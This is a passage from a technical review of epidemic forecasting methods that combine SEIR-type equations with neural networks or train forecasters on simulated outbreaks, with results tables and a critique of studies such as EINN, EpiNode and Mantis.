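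In *MPSTAN*, Mao, Han and Wang (2024) have the network learn the mixing between regions as well as the epidemic model's rates. They argue that travel data are hard to collect and often inaccurate, and that relying on them can bias a forecast. One part of the network estimates the rates within a region from that region's history, and another estimates the movement between regions from the histories of several regions together. They report that their model forecast better than the models they compared it with, both on US data from 2020, when the outbreak was still growing, and on Japanese data from 2022, when it was coming under control.

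This approach is consistent with the small effect of travel data in MepoGNN, but the network must estimate more unknowns from the same counts. MPSTAN also merges the output of the equations with the network's own features before the next step, so the equations no longer fully determine the forecast. The argument that ordinary rates can produce record counts therefore applies less directly.

### A lockdown outside the training data

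A surge can also bring concept shift, which *SL-BiLEM* tests with a sudden lockdown. The model uses SEIR equations and breaks the transmission rate into parts:

β_eff = β₀ × policy × media × compliance

β₀ is the transmission rate without any precautions. Each of the other factors has the form 1 − ρx, where x is a signal between 0 and 1, such as the strictness of restrictions, and ρ is the largest reduction that signal can cause. By default, β₀ is 0.3 and ρ for restrictions is 0.5. Mild restrictions of strictness 0.3 therefore multiply transmission by 0.85, and a lockdown of strictness 0.9 multiplies it by 0.55. If people's caution lowers transmission by a further 20% in both cases, β_eff falls from 0.204 to 0.132 when the lockdown replaces the mild restrictions.

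The neural part is small, with 16 units in its hidden layer. It sets only the compliance factor, using recent cases and the strictness of restrictions. Three constraints limit what it can learn:

- Compliance cannot fall as the risk rises.
- A penalty discourages rapid day-to-day changes in the compliance factor.
- By default, the factor cannot change by more than 0.1 in a day.

Removing the constraints raised the error by 33% on data from a school district in Illinois, more than removing any other part of the model.

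*SL-BiLEM* tests the models under distribution shift by training them on days 1 to 20 of an outbreak, when restrictions were at most 0.3, and evaluating them on days 21 to 35, under a sudden lockdown of 0.9. Its table compares the RMSE with and without the shift.

| Model | Without shift | With lockdown | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL-BiLEM | 7.12 | 10.9 | 53% |
| SEIR with a policy step | 9.95 | 21.9 | 120% |
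| EARTH (neural differential equations with SIR-like states) | 8.85 | 34.2 | 287% |
| Prophet (a statistical trend model) | 10.76 | 59.2 | 450% |
| TCN (a convolutional network) | 7.32 | 90.9 | 1,142% |

The paper's text describes the convolutional network as the most accurate model without the shift, but in its tables SL-BiLEM is slightly ahead, at 7.12 against 7.32. These figures match those for the Illinois schools, where a simple SEIR model with a threshold for cautious behaviour did best, at 6.93. The gaps are smaller than the variation between test periods, so the three models were about equally accurate. The comparison still shows that models with similar accuracy in ordinary conditions can differ eightfold under a lockdown.

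Much of that difference probably came from the information the models had rather than their architecture. The two models with the smallest increases, SL-BiLEM and the SEIR model with a policy step, had a built-in term for restrictions. The paper describes the other three as having no explicit way to represent an intervention, and a model without that information can adjust to a lockdown only after cases change. SL-BiLEM's formula also assumed that transmission falls linearly as policy gets stricter, the relationship it needed beyond the training range.

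The percentages may also mix different conditions, because the errors without the shift are averages over several test periods in the Illinois data, while the errors with it come from a single 15-day period. RMSE depends on the number of cases, so part of the increase could come from a difference in case numbers.

This test supports hybrids when restrictions are stricter than any in the training data, but it doesn't involve a record wave. The real outbreaks in the study, on a cruise ship, in a boarding school and in a school district, were also small. The model measures risk by adding up the last seven days of cases, and this signal reaches its maximum when they amount to 1% of the population. In a large surge, the model therefore couldn't capture people becoming more cautious as weekly cases rise from 1% to 5% of the population.

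The network's learned model of behaviour also goes out of date. When the researchers trained the compliance function on one period of the Illinois data and used it in a later one, the error was 20% higher than with a function fitted to the later period if the two periods were close together, and 58% higher if they were far apart. Ignoring compliance altogether made the error 132% higher.

### A learned rate that did not help

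The clearest negative result comes from Satwani and Mishra (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of mathematical, machine learning, and hybrid modeling approaches*. They trained models on COVID-19 cases from India, the United States, Italy and Japan up to 29 July 2022 and tested them on the next 223 days. Their baseline was an SEIR model whose transmission rate could change smoothly over the training period and then stayed at its last value throughout the test.

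The study tested two hybrids. In one, a machine-learning model estimated the transmission rate β from past cases and past reproduction numbers, and the SEIR equations used it to calculate cases. In the other, the model learned to correct the SEIR model's errors. The machine-learning models were tree-based, not neural networks, so the study is more a test of learned transmission rates than of neural hybrids. The table gives the RMSE in cases per day.

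| Country | SEIR, last β kept | SEIR with learned β | SEIR with learned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 5,699 | 5,699 | 4,958 |
| United States | 32,581 | 32,670 | 31,252 |
| Italy | 19,065 | 19,067 | 18,532 |
| Japan | 90,191 | 90,027 | 89,435 |

Learning β lowered the RMSE in all four countries, but only by 1% to 13%. In India, where the RMSE fell most, the average absolute error rose by 40%.

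Satwani and Mishra emphasise that a persistence baseline beat every model by a wide margin, with an RMSE of 430 in India and 4,753 in Japan. That comparison is not informative, because the baseline used the true count from the day before to forecast only one day ahead, while the SEIR model had to run for 223 days without new case counts. A fair baseline would have repeated the 29 July count for the whole test period. The comparison between the SEIR models is more useful, because both versions had to forecast the same long period.

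The learned β failed because its inputs contained little new information. One of the main inputs, the reproduction number from the SEIR fit, stayed constant after July 2022, and the learned rate became nearly constant too. MepoGNN, in contrast, received new case and movement data for every forecast and forecast only 14 days ahead, so the two studies don't contradict each other. A learned rate can improve a short forecast when recent data show that transmission is changing, but it can't provide information about a wave months away.

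The results for India also show how a susceptible term can cause errors. Both the plain SEIR model and the learned β had an average percentage error of 100% there, meaning they forecast almost no cases for seven months. The fit implied 25 infections for every reported case. The equations did not let people lose immunity, so by July 2022 the model may have had too few susceptible people left for another wave. Satwani and Mishra did not test this explanation. If it is right, a better estimate of β would not have been enough to fix the forecasts.

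## Epidemic equations in the training loss and in neural differential equations

A hybrid like MepoGNN runs every forecast through the epidemic equations, so its forecasts always satisfy them. Modellers have tried two other ways of using the equations. A physics-informed neural network makes the forecast itself, and the equations appear only as a penalty in the training loss. In a neural differential equation, the network supplies the rate at which infections change, and a numerical solver computes the infection curve from those rates.

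### Equations as a penalty

A physics-informed network usually takes only the date t as input and outputs the number of people in each group on that date. An SIR version draws three curves, Ŝ(t), Î(t) and R̂(t). Training makes this sum as small as possible:

loss = (1/n) · Σ ( Î(tᵢ) − Iᵢ )² + w · (1/m) · Σ ( dÎ/dt − βŜÎ/N + γÎ )²

The first part of the loss measures how far the curve is from the observed numbers Iᵢ on the n dates with data. The second measures how far the curve violates the SIR equation for infectious people at m dates chosen by the modeller, called collocation points. A full loss has similar terms for S and R. Because the curve is a formula in t, software can calculate its slope dÎ/dt exactly. Training adjusts β and γ along with the network, and the weight w sets how heavily violations count in the loss.

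Suppose β is 0.2, γ is 0.1 and nearly everyone is susceptible. The network's curve shows 50,000 infectious people, rising by 3,000 a day. The equation gives a rise of 5,000 (10,000 new infections minus 5,000 removals), so the violation is 2,000. Training can reduce it by making the curve steeper, or by keeping the curve and lowering β to 0.16, where the equation gives a rise of 3,000.

The penalty therefore influences a forecast without determining it. In most epidemic versions β can change over time, so a curve that levels off at the old record satisfies the equation exactly once β has fallen to 0.1. Training can also violate the equation somewhat to fit the data more closely, especially when w is small. The penalty also applies only at the collocation points. If those stop at the last date with data, nothing in the loss constrains the forecast, and a network whose only input is the date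 has to extrapolate to every future date.

### EINN

A network whose only input is the date cannot use mobility reports or hospital data. In *EINNs*, Rodríguez, Cui and colleagues (2022) addressed this by training two networks together. The first is a physics-informed network for an SEIR model with an added group for deaths. Only deaths come from data, so the network must infer the numbers of susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered people, and four rates that change over time. Extra penalties discourage sudden jumps in the rates, growth in the susceptible group and shrinkage in the recovered group. The last two assume that immunity does not wane, a reasonable simplification in 2020.

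The second network is recurrent and takes in 13 signals, including mobility, symptom surveys and hospital admissions. It makes the actual forecasts. Checking them against the equations requires their slope over time, which is hard to calculate because the output depends on a whole sequence of signals. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore train both networks to produce nearly the same internal numbers, e, for each date. The slope of the second network's output s then follows from the chain rule:

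ds/dt ≈ (ds/de) · (de/dt)

The second network supplies ds/de and the first supplies de/dt.

The forecasts cover weekly COVID-19 deaths up to eight weeks ahead for 47 US states and the whole country, with new forecasts made every two weeks from September 2020 to March 2021. The errors in the table are RMSEs divided by average deaths. The correlation measures how well the shape of each eight-week forecast matched the actual deaths.

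| Model | Error, 1–4 weeks | Error, 5–8 weeks | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network alone | 1.09 | 1.19 | 0.08 |
| Epidemic equations alone | 2.35 | 7.14 | 0.53 |
| Physics-informed network alone | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| EINN without slope matching | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| EINN | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Persistence | 0.80 | 0.93 | undefined |

The equations alone got the direction of the epidemic right more often than any other model, but their forecasts were far off in size. The physics-informed network alone was no better than persistence. EINN's error was about a third lower than persistence's in the first four weeks and 9% lower after that. The recurrent network did much worse with the same 13 signals, so the extra data alone cannot explain EINN's gain.

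This is fairly good evidence about forecasting in a surge, because the test period includes the winter wave of 2020–21, a record for the country, though not for New York, where more people had died in spring 2020. Rodríguez and colleagues call it the Delta wave, but Delta came later. They used fully revised data, which forecasters at the time did not have, and the scores average over the climb, the peak and the decline.

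They also varied the weight on the equations in four states and the country as a whole, during the climb from late November 2020 to early January 2021. Raising it from 1 to 100 lowered the error for the first four weeks from 0.41 to 0.34 but raised the error for later weeks from 0.52 to 0.57. The correlation peaked at 0.72 with a weight of 10 and fell to 0.55 at 100.

For influenza, EINN's advantage disappeared at longer horizons. A simple autoregression had an error of 0.88 five to eight weeks ahead, against EINN's 1.01.

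### The California study

*Physics-informed deep learning for infectious disease forecasting* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a more detailed model for COVID-19 in California, with nine groups. Of these, only reported cases, hospital admissions and reported deaths had data. One network estimates the curves for all nine groups. A smaller one estimates the transmission rate, mobility and vaccine doses, since fitting mobility and vaccine doses may help it estimate the transmission rate. The equations had a weight of 0.1 in the training loss.

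Each week, Qian and colleagues retrained the networks on all the data so far and forecast the next four weeks. A physics-informed network of this kind fits a single curve through time and extends it, whereas the usual neural forecaster learns from many past windows what tends to follow. The physics-informed network therefore has less opportunity to learn that waves end at a certain height. Training on only the latest 12 to 16 weeks gave about the same accuracy as training on the full history.

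The table shows average errors four weeks ahead, divided by those of a naive forecast that repeats recent values.

| Model | Cases | Admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-informed network | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Same network without the equations | 1.65 | 0.97 | 1.84 |
| Recurrent network (GRU) | 0.90 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Same equations without a network (GISST) | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.34 |

Removing the equations roughly doubled the error for cases and deaths. That comparison overstates their benefit, because a network with only the date as input has little information to forecast from without them. The GRU is a fairer comparison, and the network with equations beat it by only a small margin for cases. GISST, which fits the same nine equations by statistical methods, was better than that network for cases and much better for deaths.

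The data run from July 2020 to April 2022. Qian and colleagues attribute the two large peaks to the Beta and Delta variants, but going by the dates, the second is the Omicron wave, when cases rose well above their earlier record. They do not score that wave separately. They also chose the network's settings by comparing forecast accuracy, apparently on the same forecasts they report, so the scores are probably somewhat optimistic.

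A more serious problem is that the width of the forecast ranges comes from the spread of errors over all 70 forecast weeks, including weeks after each forecast was due. The width is also the same in a quiet month and at the Omicron peak. Even so, plain recurrent networks had a better WIS than the physics-informed network for cases at three and four weeks, although the text describes the physics-informed network as consistently better.

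The estimated transmission rate, β, did not follow the reference values, which came from the CDC's community transmission levels. Qian and colleagues attribute this to the lack of data for six of the groups. When they gave the network a handful of reference values, the estimate began to follow the trend. The forecasts were tolerable without a correct β, but forecasters could not have relied on the estimate to learn how a new variant was changing transmission.

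Zinihi, Ehrhardt and Sidi Ammi (2026), in *A Koopman-PINN Framework for Epidemic Models*, add hidden variables with nearly linear dynamics, an idea related to Redman and Mullany's matrix method. They report better long-term forecasts than ordinary physics-informed networks on simulated mpox data and on COVID-19 data from Germany, Morocco and Sweden. Those networks are a weak baseline, given how EINN's first network compared with persistence.

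### Neural differential equations

A recurrent network moves from one day's value to the next in a single jump. A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, outputs a rate of change instead:

dx/dt = f(x, t; θ)

Here x is the state of the epidemic, such as the numbers susceptible, infectious and removed, and f is the network. A solver starts from a known state, multiplies the rate of change the network outputs by a small time step, adds the result to the state, and runs the network again on the new state. If there are 10,000 infectious people and the network outputs a rise of 800 a day, a quarter-day step brings the number to 10,200.

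This does not remove the extrapolation problem. If a region has never had more than 15,000 infectious people, a network that has to output the rate of change at 50,000 has no nearby examples. *Forecasting infectious disease prevalence with associated uncertainty using neural networks* (2024) describes an alternative, the universal differential equation, which combines a mechanistic model such as SIR with a network. If the network sets only the unknown rates, as MepoGNN's does in daily steps, the fixed equations account for the scale of the outbreak. *Learning COVID-19 Regional Transmission Using Universal Differential Equations in a SIR model* (2023) reports that the method has great potential, but for short-term predictions.

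### Good fits and bad forecasts

Su and colleagues catalogue four ways in which these models fail, with plotted examples of each. They first tested neural ODEs under favorable conditions, with data from a simulated SIR epidemic, all three groups observed, and outputs constrained to be non-negative and add up to the whole population. After training on the first fifth of the epidemic, the models matched that fifth almost exactly but forecast the rest badly. The early part of an epidemic covers only a few of its possible states, so many different rate functions fit it equally well but lead to different forecasts.

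The model was next trained to run backwards as well as forwards. From a given date, it had to reproduce the five time steps before and the five after. This made its hidden state consistent with nearby data but did not fix the forecasts. When the model has only the infectious count, running it backwards over the same counts adds no information about how many people are still susceptible.

A physics-informed penalty did much better on the simulated SIR epidemic, even when the network had only the number of infectious people. It also worked on an SIRS epidemic when the network had data on every group. With the infectious count alone, the SIRS forecasts were wrong for the hidden groups and over long horizons.

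In the fourth failure, described earlier, SIRS equations with learned rates missed the later waves of real influenza-like illness. Like the penalty's failure, this one comes from the hidden groups.

### Two histories behind one curve

*Robust Inverse Reconstruction of Time-Varying Transmission Rates* works backwards from an epidemic curve to the transmission rate. For an SIR-type model, the formula is

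β(t) = N · y(t) / ( S(t) · I(t) )

where y(t) is the number of new infections a day. Surveillance gives some idea of y and I but not of S. For almost any assumed history of S, the formula gives a β that reproduces the observed curve exactly. Modellers call this ambiguity non-identifiability.

In a city of a million people where 10,000 are infectious every day for 100 days, a γ of 0.1 means that 1,000 people recover and 1,000 catch the disease each day. Immunity may last, in which case the susceptible group shrinks by 1,000 a day and the curve stays flat only because people slowly drop their precautions. Or 1,000 people a day may lose their immunity and replace those who catch the disease.

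| | Immunity lasts | Immunity wanes |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious, days 0 to 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Susceptible on day 0 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Susceptible on day 100 | 400,000 | 500,000 |
| β on day 0 and day 100 | 0.20 and 0.25 | 0.20 and 0.20 |
| Infectious on day 200 if β then stays the same | under 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Peak infectious if a variant doubles β on day 100 | about 70,000 | about 100,000 |

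Both histories obey the SIRS equations exactly, with the rate of immunity loss at zero in one of them, so the physics-informed penalty is zero for both. Their data error is also the same, so the training loss does not favor either. In the variant scenario, infections at first grow by 10% a day in both, so even data from the first days of the surge would barely help tell them apart.

*Accounting for non-stationarity in epidemiology by embedding time-varying parameters in stochastic models* points out that an SIRS model can oscillate even when transmission is constant, so waves in the data do not by themselves show that transmission has changed. The paper recovers a changing transmission rate from simulated counts, but its SIRS model and reporting process matched those that had generated the counts. Forecasters rarely know either that well.

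*Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models* (Melikechi, Young and colleagues, 2021) shows in theory why noisy data from well before the peak are a poor basis for inferring the parameters of even a plain SIR model. *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* (2023) finds that the size and timing of the peak become much easier to estimate once the data extend to the peak, which is too late for a hospital preparing for a surge. At that point the true values are, on average, more than 20 times as probable as they were before any data.

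### How EpiNode works

Su and colleagues built EpiNode, the bounded-rate model mentioned earlier, to avoid these failures. It uses only past infections and works in four steps.

1. A signal-processing method splits the infection series into a slow trend, a seasonal pattern and a fast-changing residual.
2. EpiNode extends each part into the future with a simple rule. The trend continues in a straight line fitted to its latest values, the seasonal pattern repeats its last cycle, and the residual stays at its training average.
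3. Each part drives its own small neural ODE. Another network combines the three results and outputs the transmission rate, the recovery rate and the rate of immunity loss, each within a fixed range.
4. The SIRS equations turn the rates into infections, and training compares these with the observed series.

This gives the model a basis for changing the rates after the data end, which the earlier models lacked. Much of the forecast therefore depends on last year's season repeating. EpiNode also starts by assuming that everyone who is not infectious is susceptible. This is wrong for influenza, because earlier seasons and vaccines leave many people protected. Many hidden histories fit the data, and the assumption selects one without evidence that it is the true one.

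The real data were weekly figures for influenza-like illness in the ten US health regions from mid-2022 to mid-2025, and the models were trained on the first 70%. The main results come from Region 4, in the Southeast. The figures appear to be shares of doctor visits, so an error of 0.01 would be one percentage point.

| Model | RMSE | Error in peak height | Error in peak timing |
|---|---|---|---|
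| EpiNode | 0.0093 | −0.018 | none |
| KAN-ODE (a neural ODE with a different type of network) | 0.0209 | −0.055 | 28 weeks late |
| LSTM | 0.0224 | −0.038 | 3 weeks late |
| EINN, adapted to SIRS | 0.0302 | −0.063 | 14 weeks early |

EpiNode's RMSE was 56% lower than that of KAN-ODE, the next best model in the main table, but it predicted a peak that was 0.018 too low. TimeMixer++, a general forecasting network with no epidemic equations, had a larger overall error but missed the peak's height by only 0.004 and its timing by a week. TimeMixer++ would have been more useful to a hospital planning for the worst week.

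It is unclear whether these tests include a surge beyond the training range. The training data end around September 2024 and contain two winters, while the test data include the severe 2024–25 season. Hospital admissions for influenza set a record that winter, but influenza-like illness also includes other viruses, and Su and colleagues do not compare the test peaks with the training peaks in any region. They report that EpiNode forecast the peak too low in Region 7 (around Kansas and Missouri) and Region 10 (the Northwest), and attribute this to abrupt changes in peak height that the training data barely represented. Seasons in Region 4 were more regular.

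One of their simulations is a cleaner test. They trained every model on the first tenth of an SIR epidemic, well before its peak, so the models had to forecast values far above any in their data. All nine models in the table forecast the peak too low. EpiNode's forecast was short by 0.059 of the population and the worst model's by 0.27. The true peak was therefore at least 0.27 of the population, so EpiNode missed it by no more than about a fifth of its height. That is a respectable result, though the simulated epidemic had no noise, behaviour change or interruption.

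### Bounded rates and a new variant

EpiNode passes the network's output through a sigmoid, so a rate can never leave its range, although Su and colleagues describe the ranges as soft constraints. The upper limit on β caps how fast a wave can grow. After each step EpiNode also blends 90% of the new state with 10% of the old one, so if the equations give 40% growth in a week, the model produces 36%. Training can compensate by raising β, but only up to the limit.

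A variant that escapes immunity adds susceptible people without necessarily spreading faster among them. In the vaccine example above, a new variant raised the susceptible share from 28% to 73%, so over 60% of protected people lost their protection at once. An SIRS model can return people to the susceptible group only at its rate of immunity loss. If that rate is capped at 0.002 a day, at most about 6% of immune people can become susceptible again in a month.

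The network could match the faster growth only by raising β 2.6-fold, probably beyond its allowed range. Even with a wide enough range, the forecast would peak too early and too low, because the model would still start with 28% of the population susceptible. Widening all the ranges would bring back the implausible forecasts they were meant to prevent.

### The same equations with and without a network

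Rama, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* that most tests of physics-informed networks compare them with other neural networks or with weak baselines. Their study compares a physics-informed network with a conventional mechanistic model that uses the same equations, an SEIR model with deaths and 16 age groups. It refits both every week and forecasts one to four weeks ahead.

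Unlike in EINN and the California study, Rama and colleagues trained the network once, on simulated epidemics, to reproduce the solution of the equations for any basic reproduction number R₀ between 1.3 and 3 and any delay in reporting deaths between 7 and 35 days. They then kept the network fixed and used the data only to estimate R₀ and the delay. The mechanistic model estimates the same two numbers from random simulations of the epidemic.

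They tested both on two simulated epidemics and on weekly COVID-19 deaths in London's first wave, from February to July 2020. The table shows each WIS divided by the persistence forecast's WIS.

| Test | WIS, physics-informed | WIS, mechanistic | 90% interval coverage, physics-informed | 90% interval coverage, mechanistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, R₀ = 1.5 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 55% | 100% |
| Simulated, R₀ = 2.0 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 32% | 100% |
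| London deaths | 2.63 | 3.88 | 39% | 44% |

On simulated data, the mechanistic model performed best, and both models easily beat persistence, as expected when the data come from the same equations the models use. The network's ranges were far too narrow because they reflected only uncertainty about R₀, while the mechanistic model's also reflected chance in who infects whom.

In London the physics-informed network had the lower error, but both models did much worse than persistence, whose 90% intervals contained 79% of outcomes. During the climb and around the peak, their forecasts were about twice the actual deaths one week ahead and four to seven times too high at three and four weeks. London went into lockdown in March 2020, and neither model had data on restrictions or movement. Because R₀ stayed at 1.3 or more in both models, their waves could end only when too few susceptible people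 were left. A limit on transmission in a model can therefore make forecasts too high as well as too low.

Rama and colleagues suggest that the network may have been flexible enough to follow a wave that departed from the equations. This seems doubtful, because its weights were fixed before it received any London data, and only two numbers could still change, the same two as in the mechanistic model. The two models also used different measures of fit when estimating those numbers, which could explain the gap just as well. Rama and colleagues caution that a single wave cannot settle the question.

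When the models used only the latest five weeks of data, without extra weight on the newest, the network's errors fell by 5% to 16% and its 90% intervals contained 62% of outcomes, while the mechanistic model's results barely changed. The network's errors were still more than twice those of the persistence forecast.

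## Training on simulated epidemics

The physics-informed network in the London study learned from simulated epidemics that differed in only two numbers. Other researchers vary almost everything across thousands of simulated outbreaks, some larger and faster than any on record, and train an ordinary forecasting network on them. The network contains no epidemic equations, and its loss doesn't penalize violating them. It learns only from the examples, which cover so many kinds of outbreak that a region's record wave may resemble some of them.

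### From a simulated outbreak to a training example

The modeller starts with an epidemic model and chooses a range for each of its settings, such as the transmission rate, the infectious period and how long immunity lasts. The computer draws a random value for each setting, simulates an outbreak, and repeats this thousands of times. Many simulators also include randomness, so two runs with identical settings can differ.

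Raw simulations lack the missed cases, delays and errors of official counts, so the modeller then adds them. Dudley, Magdaleno and colleagues (2026), in *Mantis*, describe how they did this for a forecasting network of the same name. Suppose 10,000 people fall ill on a Tuesday and another 10,000 on the following Sunday, and health services detect 40% of them. The simulator reports about 4,000 cases for the Tuesday but about 1,600 for the Sunday, because reporting drops at weekends. It also reports some cases up to three weeks late and adds random errors.

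The modeller then cuts the simulated series into input windows and targets, as with real data. Because the simulated waves peak at many different heights, the network is less likely to learn that waves end at a particular case count.

A modeller could roughly reproduce what the trained network does by finding every simulated outbreak whose recent weeks look like the real ones and seeing what happened next in each. *Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting* (2025) describes a forecaster that does this with a library of simulations made in advance. With either method, the forecast probabilities depend on which outbreaks the designers chose to simulate. If 1,000 simulated outbreaks match and cases double within a month in 100 of them, the forecast gives doubling a probability of 10%. If the designers had simulated higher transmission rates, cases might have doubled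 in 400 of the matches, and the probability would be 40% with the same real data.

Simulations can also help combine existing models. *A disease-agnostic approach to ensemble learning for infectious disease forecasting* (2026) uses 60,000 simulated series to learn how much weight each model should get in different conditions. It draws its test points more often from moments when cases were changing fast.

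### Forecasting COVID-19 without COVID-19 data

In *Leveraging synthetic and genetic data to improve epidemic forecasting* (2026), Osthus, Murph and colleagues tested how well forecasters could have done with only the data available on 1 January 2020. They trained small transformers, without any COVID-19 data, to take 20 weeks of counts and forecast the next four, with ranges. They then ran these models, without retraining, on weekly COVID-19 cases in the US states and Puerto Rico from June 2020 to December 2022.

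The real training data came from older respiratory diseases, including influenza, pneumonia, mumps, tuberculosis and diphtheria. The simulated data came from MutAntiGen, a program that models individual people and a mutating virus whose new variants can escape immunity and cause new waves. Osthus and colleagues started from settings that suit H3N2 influenza and widened them using data on other viruses, such as measles, dengue and Zika. They deliberately kept some unrealistic combinations, expecting the network to learn to ignore them. They made 20 imperfect copies of each simulated outbreak by speeding it up, adding noise to about half of the copies, and sometimes inserting outliers like those caused by missed or late reports.

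| Training data | Series | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Older respiratory diseases | 2,167 | 2.1 million |
| Simulated total cases | 36,600 | 8.6 million |
| Simulated cases of each variant | 36,570 | 9.8 million |
| All of these | 75,337 | 20.6 million |

Osthus and colleagues trained one network on each row of the table, which took about 12 hours per network on a laptop. They ran each network once on a state's total cases and once on each variant's cases separately, adding up the variant forecasts. This made eight set-ups.

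All eight networks had a lower average error than persistence. Their average errors ranged from 0.928 times that of persistence, for the network trained on simulated variants but given total cases, to 0.777 times, for the network trained on everything and given cases by variant. For the WIS, the ratios ranged from 0.77 to 0.63. Simulated data alone generally worked better than real data alone, and the two together worked best.

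The simulated sets were larger, which could have explained their advantage, so Osthus and colleagues retrained the networks on equal numbers of examples, from 2,500 up to 10 million where a set was large enough. Accuracy improved up to about a million examples and then levelled off. At equal sizes, the networks trained on simulations still generally beat those trained on real data, and those trained on the mixture generally beat both. The content of the simulations therefore mattered as well as their number.

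The Forecast Hub's ensemble, the benchmark from the pandemic, had a WIS ratio of 0.81 between July 2020 and 21 December 2021. Four of the eight set-ups did better over that period. All four used simulated data in training, and none had the mismatch between training data and input that hurt the worst set-up. The 95% ranges of all eight contained 84% to 88% of outcomes, compared with 80% for the ensemble. But this comparison ends just before the Omicron wave peaked, so it leaves out most of the largest surge.

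The full test includes the Omicron surge, though Osthus and colleagues do not score it separately. They report a running ratio of each set-up's error to persistence's, covering all forecasts since June 2020. From January 2021 on, the ratio stayed below 1 for every set-up except a few that briefly rose above 1 around January 2022. Those few must have done so much worse than persistence at that point in the Omicron wave that they lost the lead they had built up over a year and a half. Their WIS stayed better than persistence's throughout, so their forecast ranges were still useful.

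### A classifier for COVID-19 windows

Osthus and colleagues suspected a covariate shift (a change in the inputs) between the older diseases and COVID-19. They trained a boosted-tree classifier to distinguish 150,000 windows of real respiratory data from 150,000 simulated ones, then applied it to 6,885 COVID-19 windows. It classified more than 90% of them as more likely to be simulated than real.

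On windows held out from training, the classifier correctly labelled more than 90% of the simulated ones. It mistook just over a fifth of the older real windows for simulations, a far smaller share than for COVID-19.

Osthus and colleagues rescaled each window by its own mean and standard deviation before the test, so the classifier had to separate the windows by shape alone. COVID-19 waves therefore differed from those of the older diseases in shape as well as level, and rescaling a forecaster's inputs would not have removed the difference in shape.

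The classifier may have matched COVID-19 to the simulations because both rise and fall strongly, whereas the older series are noisy and many of their windows may contain no clear wave. Osthus and colleagues did not test this explanation. The classifier also had only two labels, so it would have assigned one of them even to a COVID-19 window that resembled neither kind of data. The result shows that the simulations were the closer match, but not that they were realistic.

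### Cases by variant

Osthus and colleagues estimate the cases of each variant by multiplying a state's total cases by the variant's share of sequenced virus samples. If a state reports 20,000 cases and 30% of its samples are Omicron, it has about 6,000 Omicron cases. The network forecasts each variant separately. The researchers then draw 100,000 random values from each variant's forecast and add them across variants to get a range for the total.

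The clearest difference came at the peak of the first Omicron wave in early 2022. In New Mexico, the networks that took in only total cases forecast a flat line or a mild decline, while those that took in cases by variant correctly forecast a steep fall. Osthus and colleagues suggest that a single variant's curve is simpler than a total that mixes several. New Mexico's total also included the earlier Delta wave, while Omicron's own curve was a single sharp rise that had begun to slow.

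Variant data should also help at the start of a wave, when the decline of an old variant can hide the growth of a new one. For example, if Delta cases fall by 30% a week while Omicron cases triple, total cases can still fall at first because Omicron is rare.

| Week | Delta | Omicron | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 500 | 10,500 |
| 1 | 7,000 | 1,500 | 8,500 |
| 2 | 4,900 | 4,500 | 9,400 |
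| 3 | 3,430 | 13,500 | 16,930 |

In week 2, the total is still lower than it was two weeks before, but forecasting each variant separately would give nearly 17,000 cases for week 3. In the test, variant data barely helped while cases were rising or about to rise, and the networks given total cases had a slightly lower average error in those phases. Nearly all the gain from variant data came when cases were falling or about to fall. This helps because growth forecasts often overshoot the peak, but it doesn't give hospitals the early warning they most need.

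The test was also easier than real forecasting. It used case counts and sequencing data as they stood in September 2023, after corrections. Laboratories take time to sequence samples and publish the results, so nobody could have made the variant forecasts at the time. Forecasts from total cases would have been possible, but with less accurate counts. Osthus and colleagues also acknowledge that they developed their simulated data and noise model after the pandemic, so knowledge of COVID-19 may have influenced their choices. Those choices include new settings for MutAntiGen, which dates from 2015.

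### Mantis

Dudley and colleagues trained Mantis entirely on simulations, covering more than 400 million days of diseases that spread from person to person, through insects or through water. The model has about 150 million parameters and combines a transformer with layers that pick out local patterns. It can take in up to 112 weeks of history and needs no retraining for a new disease.

Dudley and colleagues tested Mantis against 48 models on six diseases: influenza, COVID-19, dengue, hepatitis B, smallpox and scarlet fever. Mantis faced its strongest competition on weekly COVID-19 deaths in the US states, where they compared it with forecasts teams had submitted during the pandemic. As far as they could, they gave Mantis the data available on each forecast date, which makes the comparison fairer than one based on corrected counts. The errors and scores in the table are relative to persistence.

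| Model, COVID-19 deaths | Average error | WIS | 95% range coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mantis | 0.65 | 0.63 | 91% |
| Forecast Hub ensemble | 0.66 | 0.61 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes (mechanistic) | 0.67 | 0.63 | 93% |
| GT-DeepCOVID (neural network) | 0.82 | 0.75 | 84% |
| LSTM, retrained for every forecast | 1.37 | 1.54 | 70% |

Mantis roughly tied with the ensemble, which is impressive for a network trained without COVID-19 data. But deaths are easier to forecast than cases, and this version of Mantis also used hospital admissions, which rise before deaths do. The test covers April 2020 to November 2021, including the record winter of 2020–21 but not Omicron, and has no separate score for that winter.

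For the other five diseases, the comparison models were an LSTM and two statistical models, most of which did about as well as persistence or worse. Mantis came first or second on both average error and WIS for each disease, but beating such weak models is little evidence of how well it forecasts surges. In Alagoas, Brazil, Mantis accurately forecast the height of the 2004 dengue surge but placed the peak 18 weeks too early.

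Dudley and colleagues also trained the same network only on real COVID-19 data, adding new data as the pandemic went on. Its error was 262% higher than when it was trained on simulations. This probably exaggerates the benefit of simulations, since a network with 150 million parameters is bound to do badly after training on a few months of data. A much smaller LSTM trained on the same simulations as Mantis had an error 89% higher than Mantis's, so the large network also mattered.

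The team has since released an open simulator and dataset. Dudley, Magdaleno and Eisenberg (2026), in *Reservoir*, describe 500,000 simulated outbreaks that cover a billion days and include both true and reported infections. They say that Mantis has now forecast 16 diseases accurately and that public health agencies in several countries use it.

### Influpaint and the mix of real and simulated seasons

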